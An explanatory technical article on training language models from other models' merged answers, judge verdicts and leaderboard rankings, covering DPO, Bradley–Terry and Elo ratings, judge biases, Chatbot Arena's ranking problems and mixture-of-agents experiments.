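# Training language models on other models' pooled answers and on leaderboard rankings

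## What this training signal is and the terms needed to follow it

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT begin as language models that predict the next word of a text. Developers then train them to answer requests well, a stage called post-training. Traditionally, people write sample answers for this stage, or read two answers and mark the better one. A developer without that labour can use other models instead. Several finished assistants answer the same prompts, and the developer trains a new model on their answers, their judgments of one another's answers, or their places on a public leaderboard. The new model is called the student, and the finished assistants are called the pool.

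Suppose the prompt is "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" and three models in the pool answer it. Model A correctly explains in two sentences that air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature. Model B gives the same explanation at greater length but wrongly adds that water boils at 80°C at 3,000 metres (the figure is about 90°C). Model C wrongly attributes the delay to minerals in mountain water.

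The developer can give all three drafts to another model, which merges them into one answer for the student to copy. A mixture of agents works this way. Or the developer can ask a model to judge whether B's answer is better than C's. The option that takes the least work is to label answers by leaderboard rank, without reading them. If Model A ranks above Model C, the developer labels A's answer "better" and C's "worse".

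### Answers to copy and pairs to compare

Training on a merged answer uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The student receives the prompt and the merged answer as a fixed target, and training makes each next word of the target more probable. This treats every word of the target as correct, so if the merged answer keeps Model B's 80°C, the student learns 80°C along with the correct explanation.

A verdict or a rank label leads instead to a preference pair, which is one prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Pairs are popular because people and models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. He also warns that the chosen answer is "often not a globally correct answer", only better than the alternatives shown. For the pasta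 question, "B beats C" is a sound label even though B contains a false number.

### Reward models, judge models and verifiers

A reward model in the narrow sense is a network that takes a prompt and one answer and returns a number, the reward, for comparing answers. Developers usually build it from an SFT model by adding a final layer with a single output, and train it on preference pairs. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for predicting contests. Under this formula, an answer with reward $r_1$ beats an answer with reward $r_2$ with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

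Only the difference matters here. Add 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt and all the predicted verdicts stay the same, a known gap in the model that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, spell out. Pairs alone therefore cannot fix the point on the scale at which answers start to be good. (Papers on pooled models also use "reward model" more loosely, for any procedure that scores or ranks answers for training, including a panel of prompted models.)

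A judge model is an ordinary language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. It needs no further training. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tried three forms: choosing between two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. Their GPT-4 judge agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

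GPT-4 also failed as a judge in ways that matter for training. When Zheng and colleagues showed it two very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict only 65% of the time. On ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. It made this kind of mistake even on an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference solution cut the failures to 3. These results are from 2023, but GPT-4o did not do much better a year later. It scored about 57% on *JudgeBench* (2024), a set of difficult pairs on which guessing scores 50%.

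The reference solution helped so much because it introduced a verifier, a check on correctness that does not depend on preference. Examples include unit tests for a program and the known answer to a sum. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (Cao, Lu et al., 2024) distinguishes checks on the final result from checks on each step of the reasoning. A verifier can also produce preference pairs, with a correct solution as the chosen answer and an incorrect one as the rejected answer. A table of boiling points would reveal Model B's mistake, but no table can establish whether the explanation is clear, and the best answer to many chat requests depends on qualities like clarity.

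### The DPO loss

Developers can use preference pairs to train a reward model and then use its scores to steer the student by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a shorter route, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the student on the pairs themselves. For one pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)]\big), \qquad \text{where } c(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

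Here $y_w$ is the chosen answer to a prompt and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The student currently produces an answer $y$ to that prompt with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$. The reference model, normally a copy of the student frozen after SFT, produces it with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. The change $c(y)$ measures how much more or less likely an answer has become since DPO began. The bracket subtracts the rejected answer's change from the chosen answer's, $\beta$ scales the result, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability that the chosen answer wins. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is high.

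The formula keeps the aim of the older procedure, which was to maximise reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. The best model for that aim multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so this term cancels when the two rewards go into the Bradley–Terry formula, leaving the DPO loss.

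At the start, the student and the reference model are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the chosen answer 2.7 times as likely and divides the rejected answer's probability by 2.7, the bracket reaches 2. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to 0.60. *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses $\beta = 0.01$ for two open models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, and with that value the loss falls only to 0.68. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the student move further from its starting point before the loss flattens out.

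Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs that the student still ranks in the wrong order. The loss takes into account which answer is labeled "chosen", but not whether $y_w$ is true. The label can come from a person, a judge model or a leaderboard.

### Elo ratings

The best-known leaderboard rests on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site opened in May 2023 and had gathered more than 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). It publishes the outcome as ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If one model's rating exceeds another's by $d$ points, its predicted chance of winning a contest is

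$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

An Elo gap of zero gives each model an expected win rate of 50%, while a gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated model 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

The two names refer to different ways of calculating the ratings. In the chess version, a rating changes after every game in proportion to the gap between the actual and predicted results (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026). The order of the games can therefore affect the ratings. A Bradley–Terry fit avoids this by running one logistic regression over all the contests together (*SciArena*, 2025). The public leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry fit, according to LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announcement.

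That announcement includes a worked example based on votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first with 1124 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked tenth with 1061. With a 63-point gap, the formula gives Pro a win in about 59% of contests between the two. By these figures, a developer who always marked Pro's answer as chosen would disagree with the voters on roughly four prompts in ten.

### Three chat benchmarks and who judges them

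Human votes come in too slowly to test every trained student, so papers on pooled models rely on three chat benchmarks in which a language model replaces the human voters.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Compared with | Judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | an answer from GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | win rate, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena | an answer from GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | win rate |
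| MT-Bench | 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories | nothing | GPT-4 | grade out of 10 |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the tested model's answer over the reference model's. Without correction, it is easy to inflate with longer answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers and found that it won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. To correct for this, they fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. The corrected win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

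Arena-Hard addresses a different weakness: easy prompts do not distinguish between good models. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected demanding prompts from 200,000 in Chatbot Arena. Their judge writes its own solution first, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale, once in each order.

Chat benchmarks that use such judges look much better at telling a weak model from a strong one than at ranking closely matched models. Dubois and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the corrected AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes across 38 models. Li and colleagues looked only at 20 models from the top of the leaderboard and got 0.92 for the same benchmark and 0.93 for Arena-Hard. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) ran current judge models on votes about 20 strong, closely matched models and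 found correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8, with very wide margins of error. Single verdicts are noisy. On individual prompts, the judges' agreement with voters was at most 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the researchers' own relabelling of 200 prompts reached only 0.2.

The judges also go out of date. Lushtaku and colleagues point out that most of these benchmarks use closed models as judges by default, that the owners can alter or withdraw these models, and that OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o. A win rate from 2024 is therefore comparable mainly to other win rates in the same paper.

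### UltraFeedback and the shortage of human labels

Developers wanted model judges for training as well as testing, and the most obvious reason was cost. Lambert describes a small contract for human preference data as lasting about six weeks and costing around $500,000. Some of the early data is usually wasted, and developers have to buy more over time because the data need to come from recent versions of their own model. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them, and that many new teams use AI feedback instead. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) also describes a general move from human annotators to model judges. The leading laboratories have not made public how they divide the work between people and models.

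Cao and colleagues give a second reason, which spending more money does not fix. As models approach or pass human ability at a task, people find it harder to tell which of two answers is better, so their labels get worse.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built one of the first large substitutes, *UltraFeedback*, a dataset of 255,864 answers to 63,967 instructions. For each instruction, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. They included several sizes of the same model family so that a family's style would not give away an answer's quality. GPT-4 then read the four answers to each instruction together and scored each one from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To turn such scores into a preference pair, a developer takes the highest-scoring answer as chosen and one of the others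 as rejected.

Cui and colleagues checked the GPT-4 judge against three student annotators on 400 pairs. Ties were allowed, so guessing would score 33%. GPT-4 agreed with an individual annotator 59.7% of the time, slightly more often than the annotators agreed with each other. It agreed with them less on coding, maths and logic. An expert worked out the right answers in those areas, and the results were closer to the human verdicts than to GPT-4's.

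### Two meanings of alignment

Cui and colleagues present UltraFeedback as a way of aligning open models. In most papers on pooled answers, an "aligned" model is one that follows instructions in a way that people, or judges standing in for them, prefer. Wang and colleagues describe AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard as benchmarks of alignment with human preferences. Cao and colleagues say in a footnote that "alignment" in their survey means post-training that makes a model more helpful.

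In AI safety, "aligned" usually means that a model has safe values, or the values its developers intended. A high win rate is weak evidence of that. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations to UltraFeedback, and they warn that models trained on it may still give toxic or unethical answers to adversarial prompts. Wang and colleagues report how well their panel of judge models recognises safe answers, but this doesn't show how the student model responds to harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb.

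Even within the narrower meaning, a preferred answer can be incorrect. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback and some human-labelled data, then used it to improve a model called UltraLM-13B by reinforcement learning. The model's average win rate on three chat tests, judged by GPT-4, rose from 52.9% to 69.7%, but its average score on benchmarks with known answers, mostly reading comprehension and general knowledge, rose only from 63.3% to 64.3%. Similarly, in the pasta example, "B beats C" is a fair verdict, but a student model trained on it may well learn the incorrect figure of 80°C. Does a signal made of pooled answers, verdicts and ranks carry information about what is correct, or only about what is better than something else?

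## What a leaderboard ranking measures and when it misleads

A leaderboard vote records which of two answers a visitor preferred, and nobody checks either answer against an answer key. On Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, and called Arena by early 2026), visitors see the two models' names only after voting (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024), which keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote.

### How votes become ranks

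In the regression behind Arena's scores, each vote is a row with a column for every model: 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for the rest. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression fits one strength $\beta$ per model so that the Bradley–Terry probability $\sigma(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}})$ matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible. *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, describes this method. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, according to the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

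Giving each model a single strength is a strong assumption. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula has to predict that A beats C, even if A and C have never been compared. *The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates what happens when the prompts change over time, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind but only 20% on the other. The early contests come mostly from the first kind and the later ones mostly from the second. If D retires halfway through, its old results stay in the regression, and the final order differs from the order when D stays in, with two models ranked too high and two too low. Retirement was common on the real site. Of 243 public models, 205 had almost stopped appearing in contests by April 2025, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. Arena now keeps a public list of all retired models.

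According to the University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when the models had taken part in similar numbers of comparisons, and a newcomer could look stronger than it was. Arena's policy is to reweight the votes so that uneven sampling does not bias the scores, but a model that visitors rarely see still has a wide margin of error because it has few votes. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a model appeared more often the higher its score and the greater the uncertainty about it. But the rules of April 2026 make the chance of appearing roughly equal for all public models, with exceptions such as extra comparisons for new and leading ones.

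### What one rank averages over

Arena's visitors tend to be software developers, and they ask whatever interests them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* notes that in a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concern *Star Trek* and none mentions Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time, so a model's rank can change even when the model stays the same. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests partway through, which brought in longer and harder prompts and more coding.

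The ranking also averages over voters who want different things. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry ranking amounts to a Borda count, an election rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals the voters place below it. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 40 prefer B to C and C to A. A beats each rival 60–40, while B loses to A 40–60 but beats C 100–0. If each pair is compared equally often, B wins 70% of its contests and A wins 60%, so B ranks first even though most voters prefer A to B. Removing C from the leaderboard would put A first.

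Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, tried to separate the preferences behind Arena votes. They took 18,319 votes from 2023, all on single-turn English conversations with a clear winner. They showed GPT-4o each pair of answers, told it which one the voter had chosen, and asked for the likely reasons. After they merged similar reasons, 21 categories covered more than 89% of the distinct preferences GPT-4o had named. Clarity figured in 48% of the votes, thoroughness in 39%, accuracy in 29% and conciseness in 15%.

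They then calculated a separate Elo ranking for each category, using only the votes with that label. GPT-4 came first overall but third on conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 13B, a small open model outside the overall top six. PaLM 2, a Google model, came sixth overall and fourteenth on conciseness. A developer who wanted a student model that answers briefly would have learned little from the overall ranking.

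GPT-4o guessed the labels knowing which answer had won. When one answer is short and the other long, "conciseness" is a plausible reason only if the short one wins, so the conciseness ranking partly measures which models write short answers. Fifty human raters, who also knew the winner, chose GPT-4o's reason from a list of options more than 70% of the time. This makes the reasons plausible, but it doesn't show why the original voters chose as they did. The instructions also asked GPT-4o for *stylistic* reasons, which probably lowered the figure for accuracy.

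Vodrahalli and colleagues also used DPO to train two open models, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, on the votes in each category. Training on the conciseness votes shortened answers by about 60%. Neither model changed significantly in the accuracy category. The researchers suggest that their training method, which adjusts a small set of added weights, works better for teaching style than facts. That may be the whole explanation, but it's also impossible to tell from a vote for an accurate answer which fact decided it.

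Arena made a similar point about its own product when it introduced new web development categories in May 2026, saying that aggregated leaderboards hide important differences between coding models.

### Length and formatting

In August 2024 LMSYS asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, stood so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It added four features to the regression: the difference between the two answers in length, and in the number of headers, bold phrases and lists. The predicted probability becomes

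$$P(\text{left wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_{\text{left}} - \beta_{\text{right}} + Z \cdot \gamma\big)$$

where $Z$ holds the four differences and $\gamma$ their coefficients. As in the length-corrected AlpacaEval, the length coefficient absorbs any advantage that long answers have no matter which model wrote them. LMSYS measured length differences relative to the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (word pieces) therefore matters a great deal between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520.

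Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, the next largest. Lists had looked more important, at 0.111, when the regression left length out, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long. The corrections moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
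| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The three models tied for sixth ended up fourth, eleventh and eighteenth. A developer who had treated them as equals would have been relying heavily on how the models laid out their answers.

The corrected ranking can also mislead. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, and that length and quality can share a cause. A model that works through a maths problem step by step writes more and is also more likely to get it right. The regression may then attribute some of the improvement to length and remove it from the model's score.

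*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, introduced a similar control for emotional tone because recent models on the site seemed more expressive than older ones. In the votes it began to count in May 2026, Arena found that people favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its maker had also supplied the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both. These corrections cover only the influences on voters that somebody has thought to measure, and there may be others.

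### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly examines what happens before a score becomes public. The study found that a provider could enter several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, see their scores privately and publish only the best one. It counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals.

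Picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical. If each score has a 95% confidence interval of ±20 points, its standard error is about 10 points, and the best of ten identical entries will score about 15 points too high on average. Cohere tested this on the live site with two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B. They scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

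Arena replied that the intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so their scores agree within the expected noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a provider who keeps the better of two scores benefits from that noise.

Arena's objection about the size of the effect is stronger. The paper's simulation puts the gain at about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena replied that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ from one another, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own estimate is a gain of around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. Against an equal opponent, 11 extra points raise the predicted win rate to just under 52%, compared with 64% for 100 points. Arena adds that if the variants really do differ in quality,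 choosing the best one is a sensible use of a benchmark. This is a fair point for someone who wants good models for a pool, but a competitor who could enter only one variant is still at a disadvantage.

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let providers privately test several anonymous variants. If a model's votes were cast before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

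The more practical danger is that the model on the leaderboard may not be the one developers can download, as happened with Llama 4 in April 2025. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made clear that the "experimental" Maverick model on the board was customised for human preference. LMArena then added the public version. A developer who had put the public model into a pool because of the first score would have been relying on a different model's rank.

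### Who gets the data

Every contest sends a prompt to two providers, so popular providers also collect a lot of data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. It also estimates that open-source models had received only about 9%, which Arena disputed, putting the share of open models at 40.9%. Most of the gap arises because the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. The paper attributes another 29.7% to models with public weights but more restrictive licences, which brings the total to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

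Cohere tested whether Arena data helps by training three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, with the data making up none, 30% or 70% of the training mix. As the share of Arena data increased, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%). Repeated questions may account for part of the Arena-Hard gain, since 7.3% of the Arena prompts from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025.

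Arena replied that Arena-Hard involves no human votes, so the experiment can't show a gain of this size on the live leaderboard. That's a reasonable limit on the claim, but developers who train on pooled signals usually measure their student models on benchmarks like Arena-Hard. In this experiment, a model more than doubled its Arena-Hard win rate without doing any better on questions with known answers.

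### Deliberate manipulation

None of these distortions requires a dishonest voter, but Fleisig and colleagues studied how far a dishonest party could push a chosen model up a ranking. They used a public file of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models rather than the live site. They tested interference with the votes, the prompts and the list of competing models, all of which outsiders may be able to influence. Manipulating one of these could raise a model by as much as 15 to 20 places, and combining methods could raise one by up to 45. Nearly every model they tested could benefit, although those already near the top were harder to move.

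The weakness comes from the Borda-style averaging, so a leaderboard that uses Bradley–Terry has it even if the operator is fair. Fleisig and colleagues propose defences against each kind of interference. Their experiments show what is possible on recorded votes, not that anyone has moved a current ranking this way. They also warn that if someone has skewed an arena's prompts towards one model's strengths, later tests built from those prompts will favour similar models too.

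### compar:IA

The French government runs its own arena and makes more modest claims for it. It opened compar:IA to the public in October 2024, mainly to collect prompts and preferences in French, which are scarce in open datasets. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that the site had gathered more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026, about 89% of them in French. Voting works much as it does on Arena, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the votes and visitors' reactions to individual messages into a ranking. The team first published the ranking in November 2025 and updates it every week.

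Termignon and colleagues, who built compar:IA, write that positions on its leaderboard are "indicative rather than definitive" because they depend on which prompts people enter, who the users are and who chooses to take part. These reasons apply to Arena as well. Schools and universities use compar:IA heavily, and science and education together make up almost a third of its prompt topics. A model that explains photosynthesis well to French teenagers therefore has an advantage on compar:IA that it would not have among the programmers on Arena. For a French-speaking student model, compar:IA may still be the better guide, because its voters resemble the people who will use the model.

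### What to check before admitting models to a pool

A developer should start with the confidence intervals. Arena now reports a rank spread alongside each model's plain rank, giving the best and worst ranks the intervals allow. Suppose a model's interval runs from 1085 to 1115, and its four rivals' intervals run from 1120 to 1140, 1100 to 1120, 1080 to 1100 and 1050 to 1070. Only the first rival is clearly better, so the model's best possible rank is second. Only the last is clearly worse, so its worst possible rank is fourth. Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. A rule such as "admit the top three" would be close to arbitrary here. Even when one model clearly leads another in the overall ranking, the weaker model still wins on many individual prompts.

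The overall ranking matters less than the ranking in the category closest to the student's intended use, such as coding or a particular language. Category rankings use fewer votes, so their confidence intervals are wider and the developer may have to treat more models as tied.

It also helps to compare each model's rank with and without style control, which accounts for length and formatting in the regression. A model that drops ten places under style control may still belong in the pool, but a student trained on its answers will probably copy their length and formatting.

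A leaderboard rank needs to be recorded with its date and the model's exact version and settings. Arena lists some models separately for each level of reasoning effort, so Claude Opus 5 has one entry for "high" and another for "max". A developer who takes the rank from the "max" entry and then generates training answers at a lower effort setting is using a different system from the one that was ranked. Scores can also change after publication. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onwards.

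Finally, the developer needs a second ranking based on evidence other than votes, so it should come from tests that use a verifier. In July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank models with reward models built from millions of its users' preferences. Agreement between AutoEvals and the main leaderboard would be weak confirmation, since both are based on the same kind of vote. If a model ranks high with voters but low on the verified tests, the developer can still use it for its clear explanations, but should check its facts before a student learns them.

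## Choosing which models to pool

By this stage a developer has a shortlist of perhaps six models that rank well with voters and also pass tests with known answers. The developer can ask all six the same question, since models differ in their knowledge and mistakes, or ask the best model six times. The best model's answers will vary because a language model picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Either way, an aggregator then merges the six drafts into one answer.

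### Six models, or six drafts from one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, compared the two plans on AlpacaEval 2. They kept the same aggregator throughout, an open model called Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, and varied the number of drafts and who wrote them. These are the length-corrected win rates:

| Drafts | Each from a different model | All from one model |
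|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Three different models scored slightly lower than two, although Wang and colleagues write that scores rise steadily with the number of drafts. The second draft added 11 of the 13.5 points gained. With six drafts, using different models instead of a single one added 4.6 points.

That last figure depends heavily on which model wrote the repeated drafts, and Wang and colleagues don't name it. It appears to have been Qwen1.5-110B, which scored 56.7%, the same figure as in the table above, when they tested each of the six models separately as a proposer. In the same experiment WizardLM-2-8x22B scored 63.8%, higher than the 61.3% that all six models reached together, which is evidence against the paper's own case for variety.

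Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, used that evidence to develop a method called Self-MoA. They sampled six drafts from WizardLM at a temperature of 0.7 and gave them to the same aggregator, with the same instructions. Self-MoA won 65.7% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 59.1% for the mixture of six models. It also slightly outperformed a mixture with an extra layer, which scored 65.4% and used 13 model calls per answer instead of 7. On MT-Bench the advantage was small, 9.13 to 9.06.

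Li and colleagues picked WizardLM because it did best on the benchmark they were about to use. A developer with new kinds of prompts first has to find out which model answers them best.

Their tests with known answers are more informative because they don't involve a judge model. They took three small open models from 2024: a general one (Qwen2-7B), a coding one (DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite) and a maths one (Qwen2-Math-7B). They tried 13 mixtures of six drafts each on MMLU, on CRUX (which asks for the inputs or outputs of short Python functions) and on MATH (a set of competition problems).

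| Accuracy (%) | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model, answering once | 66.2 | 49.5 | 69.6 |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9 | 47.0 | 67.6 |
| Drafts from the best model, general model aggregating | 69.0 | 50.8 | 68.4 |
| Drafts from the best model, same model aggregating | 69.0 | 52.6 | 69.8 |

On coding and maths, every mixture did worse than the specialist answering once. The extra drafts came from models that were worse at the task, and the general model that merged them couldn't reliably identify the better drafts. In maths, accuracy fell even when the general model merged six drafts that all came from the specialist.

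### Quality against diversity

To explain these results, Li and colleagues measured the quality and the diversity of each set of drafts. Quality was the average accuracy of the six proposers. For diversity they used the Vendi score, which estimates how many *different* answers a set contains. It starts from a table $K$ of similarities between every pair of the $n$ answers, where 1 means identical and 0 means completely different. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

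$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

Six identical drafts have a Vendi score of 1, and six completely different drafts have a score of 6. Two drafts with a similarity of 0.5 score about 1.75. If three drafts answer the pasta question with the same sentence about air pressure, the other three all use one sentence about minerals, and the two sentences have a similarity of 0, the score is 2. It would still be 2 if both explanations were wrong, because the score measures how much the drafts disagree, regardless of whether they are correct.

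Li and colleagues built about 70 sets of drafts for each benchmark by changing the mix of models and the temperature. They then fitted a regression that predicts the aggregated answer's accuracy $t$ from quality $q$ and diversity $d$:

$$t = \alpha q + \beta d + \gamma$$

They put $q$ and $d$ in units of standard deviations so that the coefficients are comparable.

| Benchmark | Quality ($\alpha$) | Diversity ($\beta$) | Share of variation explained |
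|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.6 | 1.8 | 77% |
| CRUX | 4.5 | 1.4 | 69% |
| MATH | 4.7 | 2.8 | 76% |

Both coefficients are positive everywhere, so at a given level of quality, more diverse drafts help. But increasing diversity usually lowers quality, because developers do it by adding weaker models or raising the temperature. On CRUX, a one-standard-deviation increase in quality helped about three times as much as the same increase in diversity.

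I would not carry these ratios over to another pool, the numbers being so dependent on how far apart the models were.

The three models scored from 27.9% to 49.5% on CRUX, so differences in their quality could have a large effect on the results. Quality would have less scope to affect the results in a pool of closely matched models.

### When mixing still helps

Mixing models did slightly better than using a single model when the developer could not know what kind of question was coming, which Li and colleagues simulated by averaging over the three benchmarks. Six drafts from the coding model, the best of the three models overall, averaged 59.7%. Two mixtures of the coding and maths models beat that by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Sorting prompts by subject and sending each to the right specialist, if the developer can do so, helps far more and raises the average to 63.8%.

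The case for mixing models is stronger when they are similar in quality. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B both score about 66% on MMLU. With Qwen2-7B as the aggregator, six drafts from Qwen2-7B gave 69.0%, six from Llama gave 71.3%, and three from each gave 70.7%. Nobody could have predicted from the models' own scores which one's drafts would work better, so mixing them is a sensible hedge.

In another test, Li and colleagues first merged 30 drafts from Qwen2-7B in small batches and then added drafts from a second model. Llama's drafts raised accuracy by about 2 points. Drafts from the coding model, which is about 5 points weaker on MMLU, lowered it by more than 1.5 points. Adding more drafts from Qwen2-7B sometimes raised accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

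All of these experiments measure the merged answer itself. None of them trained a student on it.

### Good answerers, good proposers and good aggregators

A model's own score is a poor guide to how well it will do in a mixture. The table below compares the six models' separate scores on AlpacaEval 2, as Li and colleagues list them, with Wang and colleagues' 2024 results for each model in each role.

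| Model | Alone | As proposer | As aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2-8x22B | 53.1% | 63.8% | 52.9% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6% | 53.3% | 59.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.4% | 60.6% | 45.0% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 30.2% | 54.8% | 48.4% |
| DBRX | 25.4% | 55.1% | 41.5% |

Qwen1.5-72B ranked third when answering alone, last as a proposer and second as an aggregator. WizardLM was the best proposer, but the answers it produced by merging all six models' drafts were no better than those it wrote alone. Wang and colleagues describe Llama 3 as effective in both roles, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 45.0% as an aggregator.

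The choice of aggregator mattered even more in the 2025 paper on training students, by much the same team. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues gave the same four proposers (WizardLM, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 70B) to four different aggregators:

| Aggregator | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 62.50 | 9.17 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.47 | 9.19 | 70.8 |
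| Qwen2-72B | 59.81 | 9.19 | 79.3 |
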